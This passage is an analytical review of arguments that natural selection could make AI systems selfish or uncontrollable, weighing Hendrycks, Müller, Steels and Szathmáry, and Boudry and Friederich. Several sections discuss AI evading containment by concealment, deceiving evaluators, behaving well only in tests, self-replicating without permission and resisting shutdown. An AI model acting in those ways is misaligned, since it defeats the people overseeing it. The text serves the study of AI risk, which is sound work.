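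An agent can also harm its buyer while pleasing him. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) accepts that natural selection promotes selfishness, but argues that AI is under pressure to be useful, which makes it submissive or sycophantic, and that it has no reason to seek domination. The danger it sees is chatbots that confirm what disturbed or deluded people already believe. Hendrycks also lists flattery among the traits that help a system spread. The two accounts largely agree about what these systems will do, but the paper treats flattery as submission, while Hendrycks treats it as a possible route to selfish behaviour. Companies may correct the worst cases, and Human Progress says they would rush to deal with chatbots that encourage suicide. They have less reason to correct mild flattery, because customers like it.

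Hendrycks has a partial answer. He argues that people's choices are themselves products of competition, since a manager who prefers a scrupulous agent may still buy an unscrupulous one to keep the company alive. He therefore sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection, and describes nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. This seems right for a trading firm on thin margins but wrong for someone choosing an assistant to plan a holiday, who won't go out of business by preferring an honest one. His reply is therefore stronger in some parts of the market than in others, and a model of the kind Cowen asked for would have to include that variation.

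Cowen's suggestion about contracts comes from the economics of hiring someone whose effort you can't observe. If the worker is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome, the employer can in effect sell it the job for a fixed fee and let it keep whatever the work brings in. The worker then bears the full cost of slacking, so it has no reason to slack. A risk-averse worker would want some guaranteed pay and would do less. Cowen adds that if AIs did no work, people would stop investing in them, which is a form of selection.

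Such a contract works only if the AI has something to lose and somebody can penalize it. An agent with no assets of its own can take large risks and leave its owner with the losses. A contract that suits both parties also doesn't protect anyone else, so a perfectly obedient agent could still defraud strangers on its owner's behalf. Cowen limits both of his ideas to an early period. Hendrycks's worst predictions concern a later period, when people no longer decide much, but the early period determines which systems enter it.

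In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) restated the argument and said that natural selection makes some misalignment inevitable. This is easier to defend than the claim that selfish agents will dominate, because there would still be some misalignment even if designers kept aggressive machines below one in a thousand by resetting them.

### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks supports the second premise mainly with examples from animals. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. Researchers have attributed about a quarter of cub deaths to these killings. A male that cared for every cub would father fewer cubs. Cuckoos leave their eggs for other birds to raise. These examples show that selection can favour violence and deceit, but not how often it does, and Hendrycks accepts that it sometimes favours cooperation.

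Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, for behavior that helps information spread, whatever the motive. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a person without a job has often behaved selfishly in this sense, as has a technology that makes itself harder to stop using. The definition would also cover a mechanical loom that put weavers out of work. Even an AI that sacrifices itself for similar AIs counts as selfish, because it helps to spread information that they share.

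This definition is so broad that selection will almost certainly produce selfish AI, but that result is less alarming than it sounds. Hendrycks acknowledges in an appendix that selfishness doesn't necessarily involve collusion, power-seeking or even self-preservation. An agent may spread faster by giving some of its resources to its offspring than by hoarding them. To conclude that selfish AI is dangerous, he must also claim that deceiving people and taking power from them will help AIs spread. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao titled a 2026 paper in the journal Philosophy of Science *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, and the looseness of the term gives some reason to look for the danger elsewhere. A system that replaces people because it is cheaper could leave them without income or influence even if it does nothing hostile.

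### Whether altruism would extend to people

Evolution has produced a good deal of altruism, so Hendrycks has to explain why AI would be different. Vampire bats feed neighbours that failed to find blood that night, and some bacteria die to supply their colony with nitrogen. He reviews the mechanisms that biologists and philosophers use to explain such behaviour, and argues that they would lead AIs to help each other but not people.

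Direct reciprocity means helping someone who is likely to return the favour. In the standard model, it can sustain cooperation if the chance of another meeting exceeds what the helper gives up divided by what it gets back. If an AI gives up 1 to help a person and gets back 5, the chance must be above 20%. If the person can return only 1.1, it must be above 91%, and if the person can return less than 1, repeated meetings cannot sustain cooperation. Hendrycks expects human help to lose its value once AIs surpass people at everything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates both of his premises, adds that involving people in decisions would only slow AIs down, so they would have no more reason to cooperate with us than we have to cooperate with gorillas.

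This probably underestimates what people have to offer. As long as they own the power stations and chip factories, they can return a great deal to an AI that outperforms them at every task. Economists would say that someone who is better at everything can still gain from trade, because time spent on one job can't be spent on another. Cheap copying weakens that point, since an AI could run another copy of itself to do the second job, and hiring a person would make sense only if it cost less than the extra hardware and electricity. Reciprocity therefore depends less on how clever people are than on whether they keep control of things that AIs need. But AIs then have a reason to take that control if they can do so easily.

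Indirect reciprocity works through reputation, because those known to help others receive more help. AIs that trade with one another would have reason to care about their reputations, but mistreating a person would damage an AI's reputation only if the other AIs objected. They might object if they took the mistreatment as evidence of how that AI treats anyone weaker than itself, since any of them could one day be the weaker one. Hendrycks doesn't discuss this possibility, and it is hard to say how much it would protect people.

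Kin selection favours helping relatives, who are likely to carry the same heritable traits. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when relatedness exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit, an inequality that Hendrycks reverses. If the helper makes one fewer copy of itself so that a relative can make three more, selection favours helping when relatedness is above one third. People's relatedness to an AI is effectively zero, so even under the correct rule, no benefit to them would be large enough to justify any cost to the AI. Exact copies of one model have a relatedness of 1, so selection would favour any help whose benefit exceeds its cost. Hendrycks's worry that AIs would favour each other is strongest for such copies.

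He also says that we are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. The comparison is a little misleading, because Hamilton's rule depends on whether the one who benefits is more likely than average to pass on the trait that caused the help, not on overall similarity.

In group selection, groups whose members cooperate outcompete groups whose members don't. Hendrycks thinks groups of only AIs would beat mixed groups unless the people added something, and that competition would make groups harsher toward outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop and attack other troops. But the groups that compete today are mostly companies and states, which contain both people and software. A company whose agents sabotage its staff will do worse than one whose agents help them, just as selection among whole *Aspergillus*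 organisms works against the particles that kill their cells. This protects employees and citizens as long as their organisations need them, but it doesn't protect outsiders, whom the agents may exploit.

Finally, Hendrycks argues that we could rely on smarter machines to become more moral only if moral truths exist and reason can find them, if those truths are good for people, and if AIs that know them act on them. If each of these independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all three would be only about 51%. He especially doubts that moral truths would be good for people. A utilitarian AI, which tries to maximise total pleasure, might replace people with digital minds that use less space and energy. An AI that followed Kant would not lie to people or kill them, but it need not care whether they flourished.

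These are good reasons not to count on machines discovering ethics for themselves. They matter less if developers can train a system on values that people already hold. The evolutionary objection still applies, however, because companies will make fewer copies of a system if its scruples lose it business, regardless of how it acquired those scruples.

### Hendrycks's countermeasures

Hendrycks expects every defence to have weaknesses, so recommends using several at once. One is to choose better training objectives, the scores that determine which behaviour training reinforces. Systems often find ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted. An AI trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle three targets for points and never finished the course. Hendrycks also describes a Paris dog that pushed children into the Seine to be rewarded for saving them, and people in colonial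 Delhi who bred cobras to collect a bounty. Cowen calls both examples anomalous and says the cobra story is probably false. The boat-racing example is better evidence because researchers trained the AI and saw the behaviour themselves.

Objectives also work less well on agents that behave well only when someone is watching. Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because their software ran the engine differently during them. Hendrycks notes that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because aggressive people restrain themselves when they expect to be caught. Punishment still reduces harm in such cases but does little to remove the disposition toward aggression.

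Hendrycks suggests using a simulated parliament to decide which values to train. Someone who is 40% confident in utilitarianism and 30% confident in each of Kantian ethics and virtue ethics would give each theory that share of the delegates, who would bargain and vote on what the AI should do. This could stop one theory from pushing an AI to extremes, but it wouldn't stop competition from removing the values afterwards. Hendrycks fears that if AIs could edit their own values, those that came to value only their own propagation would outcompete the rest.

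Other defences work inside the system. An artificial conscience is a separate module that examines each action an agent considers and blocks the unacceptable ones, even when nobody is monitoring the agent. It might catch much that testing misses. However, the argument about weaker constraints applies here too, because a developer who leaves the module out gets an agent with more options. Inspectors could also try to read a model's internal workings and compare what it believes with what it says. Hendrycks warns that an agent that sincerely believed its harmful plan was safe would pass this check, and selection would favour such agents if honest ones were caught more often.

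His most unusual proposal is an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for a power that keeps the peace. A coalition of AIs, set up with human help, would band together against any AI that tried to dominate. He takes the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early human groups stayed fairly equal because the weak joined forces against would-be tyrants. In the Hawk–Dove game, the coalition's members would be retaliators, with an advantage over lone retaliators because they fight together.

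The coalition fails if one AI is stronger than all the others combined. It could also turn on people, which Hendrycks says would be catastrophic. He would reduce that danger by making its members depend on human wellbeing to function, as reef corals depend on the algae inside them, but he expects evolution to find ways around any dependence people impose. In peacetime, selection could also make its members less ready to fight, as it can with other retaliators, unless their owners maintain that readiness.

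Because every costly safeguard puts whoever adopts it at a disadvantage, Hendrycks also wants governments to impose safeguards on everyone. His model is American aviation, where regulators must approve an aircraft before it enters service and deaths in commercial flights have fallen by 95% in twenty years. He urges governments not to build AIs that can suffer, and not to grant AIs rights for several decades, since rights would limit people's ability to remove dangerous ones. He also calls for unprecedented cooperation between companies and countries to end the competition.

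In a market, an agreement to sell only strict agents may work even if some developers don't join. If nine developers agree and the tenth refuses, the tenth keeps its 2% advantage, but the other nine and their customers could cancel it by taking away about 2% of its earnings. Refusal is harder to deter in war. Hendrycks imagines commanders who believe they have a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but would certainly lose the war if only the enemy used them. They might well accept the risk, and a small loss of earnings would not change their minds.

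## Machines that reproduce without human permission

In Hendrycks's argument, people choose which systems to copy, even if competition pushes them to choose badly. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels worry more about what happens once people no longer make that choice. They think evolvable AI may soon emerge from current work on systems that generate text and code, act on their own, or control robots. They also think people who debate AI safety have paid too little attention to this possibility.

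### From breeding to running wild

In their breeder scenario, people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction. Developers already work this way. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, says the three give abundant examples of engineers improving prompts or whole models through repeated rounds of variation and selection. Sina's *Proc. Natl. Acad. Sci* (2026), a Chinese summary of their paper, lists Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which evolve the instructions given to a model, and AutoML-Zero, which evolves learning rules and has rediscovered some classic ones. The software produces the variants in these experiments, but engineers choose what counts as a good score and can stop the run. The same is true of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code.

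The ecosystem scenario has no score. A program leaves more copies if it gets more computing time, money or help, by whatever means.

Many arrangements would fall between the two. *Real-World Robot Evolution* (2021) sorts evolving robots into four types, according to whether people help to select the parents and whether they help to make the offspring. It notes that robots still need help with the making, because 3D printers cannot produce good motors or logic boards. Software could fall into any of the four types. An agent might copy itself onto rented servers while its owner deletes the copies he dislikes, so that he influences selection without controlling reproduction. Or a cloud company might automatically launch another copy of any agent that had enough money to pay for it. The company's machines would then do all the copying, but an agent that stole its money from others would multiply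 as fast as one that earned the same amount by working.

In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues suggest that AI might get from the first scenario to the second by using leverage over people. A system able to deceive people and act in the world would have such leverage, and could use it to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation. They cite recent experiments on self-copying as a sign that this is possible.

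### Harm without much intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect trouble well before AI matches human intelligence, because simple organisms often exploit complicated ones. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives their example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. A rabid dog may attack and bite, and its saliva carries the virus into the next animal. Viruses whose effects on the brain happened to help them spread left more copies, and over a long time this selection produced the manipulation. A program could likewise exploit people without understanding them. Chain letters have already done so by promising luck to whoever copies them and misfortune to whoever doesn't.

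Rabies shows that a replicator with no intelligence can do great harm, and can even make another creature aggressive. It is weaker evidence that such a replicator could dominate people, because people control rabies by vaccinating dogs. A crude program would also face opponents who, unlike dogs, could study it and change their defences within days.

The same researchers think AI could cause harm without manipulating anyone, because it draws on resources that people also need. They argue that an efficient self-replicating system will eventually divert resources vital to human survival. Suppose such a system attacks nobody, but uses a thousandth of the world's electricity and doubles in size every year. After six years it would use about 6%, after nine years about half, and after ten years it would need more than the world's entire supply.

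However, the calculation assumes that the owners of the power stations keep supplying the machines. Growth would probably stop once people began to cut the machines off, unless the machines had their own supply or had become too useful to lose. After that, the copies that kept multiplying would be those that could hold on to electricity against its owners' wishes, which counts as aggression in this subject. Harmless growth can therefore create conditions that favour aggression, but only if it leads people to cut off the power.

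### Why machines could evolve faster than animals

Machines could evolve faster partly because software, unlike most animals, can pass on what it learns, a process biologists call Lamarckian inheritance.

Variation in machines can also be directed. Mutations in animals arise whether or not they help, and most don't, but a system that understands its own code can propose changes that are likely to work. If one in 10,000 random changes is an improvement, compared with one in ten proposed changes, the system needs on average a thousandth as many trials to find each improvement.

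Machines can also acquire working parts from unrelated lineages. Bacteria do this with small loops of DNA, which is one reason antibiotic resistance spreads between species. Sina describes how agents can similarly draw on public code libraries. Suppose a useful module takes a lineage 100 generations to develop, and a system needs ten of them. A lineage working alone would need 1,000 generations to develop them one after another. Ten lineages that each develop a different module and then share would all have the full set soon after generation 100.

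Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming", but the three mechanisms would affect aggression differently. Borrowing is the most worrying, because a gentle lineage that never produces an aggressive variant could still pick up an aggressive routine from another lineage, perhaps bundled with something useful. Directed variation might instead protect against aggression. Random mutation will eventually produce any change, but a gentle system that chooses its own changes may decline to make harmful ones, and selection can't favour a change that never occurs. This protection lasts only as long as every lineage within reach also declines to make them.

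### Containment and resistance

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that trying to stop AI from copying itself without permission could make matters worse, for the same reason that antibiotics breed resistant bacteria. A drug kills most of an infection, but the bacteria that survive are disproportionately those with some resistance, and they now have the food and space to themselves. Their descendants inherit the resistance, so the next dose has little effect. In the same way, the three argue, any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever escapes it.

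The argument is right that stricter control selects more strongly for evasion, as a simple example shows. Each unauthorised program makes two copies of itself and then stops, and security software deletes some of the copies. A variant has a trick that gives each of its copies a one-in-five chance of being completely hidden. Without security software, the trick gives no advantage. If the software deletes half of the copies that aren't hidden, 50% of ordinary copies survive and 60% of the variant's do, so the variant does a fifth better. If it deletes 99% of them, 1% of ordinary copies survive and 20.8% of the variant's do, so the variant does about 21 times better.

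A variant can do better than other programs without spreading. Under the strict regime, this one leaves 2 × 0.208, or about 0.4, surviving copies per program, so it dies out too. Under the lax regime, it leaves 1.2 and multiplies. Imperfect control can therefore work, as long as it keeps every variant below one surviving copy per program. In this example, catching 63% of visible copies would be enough.

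A better trick that worked three times in five would let the programs multiply however high the deletion rate. Whether it appears depends on how many copies the programs make before they disappear. Starting from 1,000 programs, they make about 2,000 further copies if the software deletes 99%, and about 20,000 if it deletes 55%. If one copy in a million has the trick, the chance that it appears is 0.2% in the first case and 2% in the second. If the software deletes less than half, the programs keep multiplying and the trick will eventually appear. The argument is therefore strongest against weak deletion. It also assumes that new variants come from copying errors. A program that could study the security software and design its own trick would need far fewer attempts.

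*Szathmáry Eörs* (2026), Qubit's Hungarian report on the paper, says the researchers believe current efforts to limit self-reproduction may already favour traits that help systems get round controls.

A program can evolve to resist deletion without becoming aggressive. Similarly, drug-resistant bacteria are harder to remove than their relatives but not necessarily more harmful to the patient. A program might escape deletion by looking like ordinary software, using little power, or being so helpful that nobody reports it. If people search hardest for the programs that do the most damage, containment could even favour mild ones. A program could also survive by attacking the security software, but disabling it would help every other program on that computer too, whereas hiding helps only the program that hides. Selection should therefore usually favour concealment over attack, unless a program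 can disable the security software for itself alone or has no competitors on that computer.

### Breeding for intelligence

The same authors argue that even complete control over reproduction might not last, because of what AI developers breed for. They contrast AI developers with farmers, who have selected cows for milk and sheep for wool. Neither trait affects a farmer's ability to decide which animals mate, and thousands of years of breeding have left livestock easier to control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which they measure with benchmarks. The abilities that raise a benchmark score, such as planning and predicting what people will do, also help a system deceive its evaluators and escape their control. So developers who want only cleverer systems would also get more evasive ones.

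Breeders call this a correlated trait and have formulas for it. Suppose the correlation between ability and evasiveness is 0.3, where 1 means the two always go together. If developers raise ability by one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) in each generation, evasiveness rises by 0.3 of its own standard deviation each time. After ten generations, it has risen by three standard deviations without anyone choosing to increase it.

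Developers can resist this by selecting on both traits at once, favouring systems that are clever but no more evasive than average. If both traits are fully heritable and the developers can measure them exactly, holding evasiveness steady reduces progress in ability by about 5%. With a correlation of 0.9 between the traits, the reduction is 56%. A company could easily accept a 5% loss, but a 56% loss would be very hard to accept if its competitors ignored the problem. Müller and colleagues name this trade-off between usefulness and controllability as one reason why breeding can go wrong.

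Evasiveness is harder to measure exactly. The three researchers point out that evaluators have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. A system that causes a disaster once in a million actions, on average, has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a fault. A million copies of it, each taking 100 actions a day, would cause about 100 disasters daily.

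Steven Novella, writing for The NESS (2026), remarks that nobody has ever bred an animal to be more intelligent than humans. The reassuring record of domestication comes from animals that never came close to outwitting their owners, so it is weak evidence about machines that might. But there is also no case of a breeder losing control in this way, and the whole argument depends on the size of the correlation, which is unknown.

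The argument is about control, and a clever system that escapes its owner's control could still be gentle. Developers select for gentle behaviour, much as people who domesticated dogs kept the ones that didn't bite. Greater intelligence could make it harder for them to tell whether they succeeded, since a clever enough system can behave gently in tests whatever it does elsewhere. If it then reproduced without permission, its conduct would depend on which behaviour helped it reproduce in its new surroundings, as in the hawk-dove game.

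### A major transition

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe what might follow as a "major transition in evolution". Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith introduced the term in 1995. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, they meant chiefly a change in how organisms store and pass on information. They added that things that once replicated independently can afterwards replicate only as parts of a larger whole. The complex cell, the usual example, probably arose when a bacterium came to live inside another microbe, and neither partner's descendants can now reproduce alone. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts eight, or perhaps seven, such transitions in nearly four billion years.

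The uncertainty about how many major evolutionary transitions there have been affects whether evolving AI would count as one. The original list ended with human language, which changed how people pass on information but didn't merge them into a larger organism. Critics complained that the list mixed these two kinds of event. Evolving AI would clearly qualify as the first kind, since files are a new way to store heritable information. It would qualify as the second only if machines, or people and machines, lost the ability to reproduce separately.

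Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI could replace people or at least dominate them. Replacement would not be a transition by the second test, because people and machines would not have joined together. The biologist Paul Rainey, in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), concentrates on transitions that create a new, higher-level unit of selection, and considers a possible human–AI symbiosis. Symbiosis would tie the machines' success to people's, so machines would gain less from harming them, though people might have as little choice in the arrangement as the bacterium did. The term "major transition" therefore indicates the size of the change but not whether it would be violent.

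### Controlling the process

The researchers' remedies follow Lewontin's conditions fairly closely. Above all, they want people to keep centralised control of AI reproduction, and they say this control must be "absolute and complete". An earlier paper, *Robot Evolution* (2021), recommends that robots reproduce only in a central facility, where staff could count them, limit the number built each day, test each one before release and shut down the whole process with a kill switch. Such a facility could have a monopoly because robots need motors and circuit boards that few places can make. Software is harder to control this way because it needs only a computer with enough memory, and once a developer has published a model's weights, no single facility can control who copies them.

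They would also treat model variants as genetic material, keeping pedigrees as laboratories do for strains of bacteria. If inspectors found that one fine-tuned model was draining other agents' accounts, they could trace its relatives and check those too. Pedigrees would not record anything that spread by imitation, and anyone who wanted to hide a model's ancestry could leave it out of the register.

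Their remaining proposal is to change selection so that deception and escape are no longer rewarded, partly by easing the market pressure that favors speed over care. This proposal bears most directly on aggression. A company with perfect control over copying could still breed aggressive agents if they made money, and a complete pedigree would record the breeding without preventing it. Lowering the rewards for aggression would reduce the incentive to breed such agents, and it would keep working among escaped programs to the extent that they still depended on people for money and electricity.

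Rana and Singh want regulators to add an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing practice. It would examine the whole system around a model rather than the model alone.

### Moravec's wildlife

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, drew a similar line in the 1990s, but put it between Earth and space. The journalist Charles Platt reported his forecast in the *Wired* article *Superhumanism* (1995). On Earth, robots would work for companies that people still controlled. They would never complain and would always be eager to please, and humans would live like pampered pensioners. Companies would also send small "seed colonies" into space, where robots would use local ores and sunlight to build whatever they needed, including copies of themselves. These colonies would cause no trouble either, as long as the companies supervised them.

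Then one of the companies goes bankrupt and abandons its research division in space. Moravec calls the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The robots keep the drive to compete and be efficient that their makers gave them, but nobody now decides what they may do with it. Their abilities evolve without limit.

The robots in Moravec's story were obedient because somebody supervised them. When the bankruptcy ended that supervision, the same design ran wild, though the robots had not rebelled or escaped. The story therefore usefully supplements the containment argument, which assumes that people are trying to keep control and that something gets past them. An AI agent whose owner died could end up in the same position if its account kept paying for servers.

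Moravec is less clear about whether the wild robots would fight. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* he imagines them spreading until little undeveloped territory is left, after which success depends on refining their use of the matter and space they already have. A robot could then grow either by fitting more computation into its own asteroid or by taking a neighbour's. In the Hawk–Dove game, the choice would depend on how damaging a fight would be. Moravec gives no reason to think that refinement would always take fewer resources than fighting.

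He expected the descendants of these machines to eventually absorb Earth, and he thought this was both desirable and inevitable. His forecast of human-level robots by 2040 is a guess about engineering, and the argument about supervision doesn't depend on it. His prediction about Earth assumes the machines would find something here that they couldn't get more easily elsewhere.

### Must machines make Earth uninhabitable?

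The AI safety writer Remmelt Ellen and the systems theorist Forrest Landry make the most extreme claim of this kind. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum, sets out their theory that any fully self-sufficient system of machines will, over the long term, make Earth uninhabitable for biological life. They consider it impossible in principle to make such a system compatible with life, and conclude that the only safe course is never to build artificial general intelligence.

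They argue that hardware and living things need different physical conditions. Making computer chips, for instance, takes extremely high temperatures. A self-sufficient system would run its own mines, factories and power stations, which would affect their surroundings in countless ways that nobody designed. Some of these effects would happen to help the machinery last longer or expand. Parts that had such effects would become more common, whatever the goals of the system as a whole. Over time the environment would drift toward conditions that suit machines and kill people.

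The machines could be fond of people throughout, because hostility plays no role in this. On this account, having only one AI wouldn't help either, because its parts would be partly independent and could compete with each other.

In an exchange under *The convergent dynamic we missed*, a reader raises what seems to be the best criticism, that intelligent engineering already works much faster than selection. Machines that wanted to keep Earth habitable could notice a harmful drift and correct it long before selection had carried it far. The reply is that speed matters less than comprehensiveness, because selection acts on every effect a machine has, while engineers, human or artificial, can correct only the effects they detect.

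Like the point about imperfect containment, the reply has some force against small, hidden changes, but it doesn't prove impossibility. By the Price equation, designers can hold back a variant that spreads 1% faster per generation by resetting about 1% of its copies each generation. Ellen and Landry would have to show that some lethal change must always escape correction at the required rate. But a change big enough to heat the planet or poison its air is about the easiest kind to detect, and it has to become that big before it kills everyone.

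Defenders of the theory also say that restraint would have to be nearly universal, because any group of machines that kept expanding would outgrow the rest. This is true if the restrained machines only hold back, but if they also stop the ones that expand, restraint can survive without being universal, as it does among retaliators. The restrained machines would need the strength and willingness to do this for as long as machines existed, and selection might weaken both during long periods of peace. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to share a planet with self-sufficient machines, but it is far from proof that they would be fatal.

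## The view that AI is domesticated

Ellen and Landry worry about machines that run their own mines and factories. Today's AI systems, by contrast, run on computers that people own, and people decide which systems to build, sell and switch off. Several writers think this is a good reason to expect AI to stay gentle.

The simplest argument is that nothing in AI's past could have made it aggressive. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador trace the impulse to dominate to a survival instinct, which AI never developed because it never needed to evolve. As Turing Post summarises them, they add that intelligence helps achieve goals but doesn't supply them, and that in animals the pursuit of dominance correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker takes a similar view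 in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, where he treats subjugation by AI as a more dubious danger than climate change or nuclear war.

LeCun and Zador soon argued in public with the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. A later post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, reproduces the exchange. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep itself running and gather resources. Russell's slogan for it is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." If he is right, a machine could resist its owners even if it had no evolutionary history.

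LeCun and Zador's argument describes only how machines start out. The thousand robots on the plain had no survival instinct either, yet aggression spread among them once they began to copy themselves. Selection can act without testosterone, as it does on the mitochondria of bread mould. A reassuring argument about machines that reproduce would have to address how selection would act on them.

### Degrees of Darwinism

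In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but deny that this tells us much about what AI will become. The conditions are only a minimum, and populations that meet them can evolve in very different ways.

They describe the differences with a framework from Godfrey-Smith's later book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), which places each population in an abstract "Darwinian space". One dimension is how faithfully individuals copy themselves. Another is how much their success depends on their own features rather than luck. A third is whether small changes in design usually make small changes in success, so that a population can improve step by step. Populations that score high on all of these, as most animals do, are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution. Marginal cases include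 most computer viruses, which copy themselves but never vary, and empires, which can grow at their neighbours' expense without having offspring.

Boudry and Friederich think AI differs somewhat from the paradigm case of natural selection. The machinery that copies DNA makes about one error in 100,000 letters, and after proofreading and repair the rate in complex cells is generally no more than one in ten billion. Those rare errors supply much of the variation on which selection acts. The source of variation in AI is unclear. It might come from copying errors or from designers' edits, in small steps or in complete redesigns, and Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't say which. Developers also borrow freely from one another, which mixes lines of descent, and Boudry and Friederich say natural selection then "loses traction".

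The point about borrowing seems weaker than the rest. Bacteria constantly trade genes across lineages, as Boudry and Friederich note, and they still evolve drug resistance. When lineages mix, selection can favour a routine that moves between them even if no lineage lasts long.

Boudry and Friederich's main point is that engineers can use foresight in developing AI. An engineer who partly understands how a system works can propose changes that are likely to help, and can also choose which versions to keep. Choosing matters more, because even random variation will lead where the engineer wants if he discards everything else. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders who select deliberately, then discussed people who improve their animals without meaning to, and only then turned to nature, which has no aims. Boudry and Friederich place AI near the beginning of that series, close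 to deliberate breeding.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of sliding from a broad notion of selection to a narrow one. He uses Lewontin's definition, which covers every kind of selection, to show that AI is subject to it. He then predicts selfishness, which in their view follows only from blind selection, where nobody with foresight does the choosing. Hendrycks had said that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that a population can evolve under either, but say the kind of selection determines whether the result is selfish.

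This is a good objection to drawing conclusions about software from lions and cuckoos. It doesn't show that AI will be gentle, because someone who chooses with foresight may want a fierce system.

### Who controls reproduction

Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by whether people control reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed freely have gone feral. AI systems are domesticated by the same test, since people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

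Breeders have selected many breeds of dog for meekness and obedience, and people often kill a dog that attacks them or keep it from breeding. All three of Lewontin's conditions hold, yet these dogs are the opposite of selfish. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, predicts that selection will work the same way on AI, so that systems with even a slight edge in serving people will multiply and those that don't do what people want will die out.

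One could still call such animals selfish in Hendrycks's broad sense, which covers anything that helps information spread. The genes of cocker spaniels spread by giving the dogs floppy ears that people find cute, so one could say the genes manipulate breeders into copying them. Boudry and Friederich think this description explains nothing, because the breeders' preferences already explain the ears. It also gives no reason to expect spaniels to be aggressive.

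They caution that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Breeders have produced fighting dogs as well as spaniels. If an army selects the weapons that kill most effectively, those weapons are domesticated too.

Boudry and Friederich also consider systems that take over their own development. Such systems would no longer be domesticated, but their evolution need not be blind, because they could plan their successors as human engineers do. Boudry and Friederich doubt that machines much smarter than people would leave their future to trial and error. That seems reasonable, but it leaves open what the machines would plan for. They could, for example, deliberately design successors to hold more territory. If many systems each planned for themselves, they could also end up in a contest that none of them wanted, as companies do.

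### What markets reward

Competition between companies can produce results that no company intends, which is a difficulty for Boudry and Friederich. They answer that a product multiplies in a market if it satisfies customers, regulators and courts, so selfish systems should have no advantage as long as these groups select for traits unrelated or opposed to selfishness.

They support this with two dangerous technologies that grew safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and carelessness can ruin them. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, even counting its accidents, although some early critics predicted that companies racing to build cheap reactors would lower safety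 standards.

But airline passengers have an unusually strong reason to demand safety, since they are on the plane. A customer whose AI agent cheats strangers suffers little of the harm and may share the profit. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because a reactor accident also harms people who never bought the electricity. Strict regulation is probably a large part of why nuclear power became safer, though Boudry and Friederich report complaints that it has become excessive. The two histories show that a well-regulated industry can become safer while it competes, but they are weaker evidence about a loosely regulated one, which is the case that worries Hendrycks.

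Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate. Reactor inspectors can check for well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, but a general-purpose AI can go wrong in too many ways to list, and even its makers do not fully understand how it works. They reply that a system with many uses will face many kinds of test, and that opacity is not new. Plant breeders worked for centuries without understanding heredity, and sometimes reactivated a dormant gene that made potatoes poisonous. Boudry and Friederich argue that such ignorance makes accidents more likely but does not give selfish systems an advantage.

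The two sides disagree mainly about whether selfish systems would leave more copies than others. Boudry and Friederich expect that they would not, arguing that buyers and regulators oppose selfishness. Hendrycks expects that they would, arguing that ruthless agents win business. Neither side offers measurements, and the answer could differ between a toy shop and an arms company.

### One breeder, many breeders or none

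Müller, Steels and Szathmáry said in their paper on evolvable AI, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that the comparison with domestication is too comforting. Boudry replied in 2026 with *Domesticated, not feral*, a commentary in the same journal, and with a longer essay. The three researchers answered the commentary in July, and Boudry replied to them in *What Does AI Want?*

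Their first objection was that Boudry and Friederich assume somebody is in charge. Users, hobbyists and competitors all influence what spreads once developers publish a model's weights and strangers copy one another's agent templates. They wrote that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

Boudry answered that breeding without central control is still breeding. Thousands of people bred dogs and medieval crops without a central programme. They made their own choices, often without thinking about the long-term effects, and the results were varied. He argued that a similar variety of breeders makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

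He is right about the distinction, but harm doesn't require convergence, and breeders can compete. Suppose 5% of agents belong to people who breed them to be ruthless, and these agents earn enough to leave 10% more copies per round than the rest. They would make up half of all agents after 31 rounds. This could happen without anyone wanting a population that was half ruthless, even though a person approved every copy.

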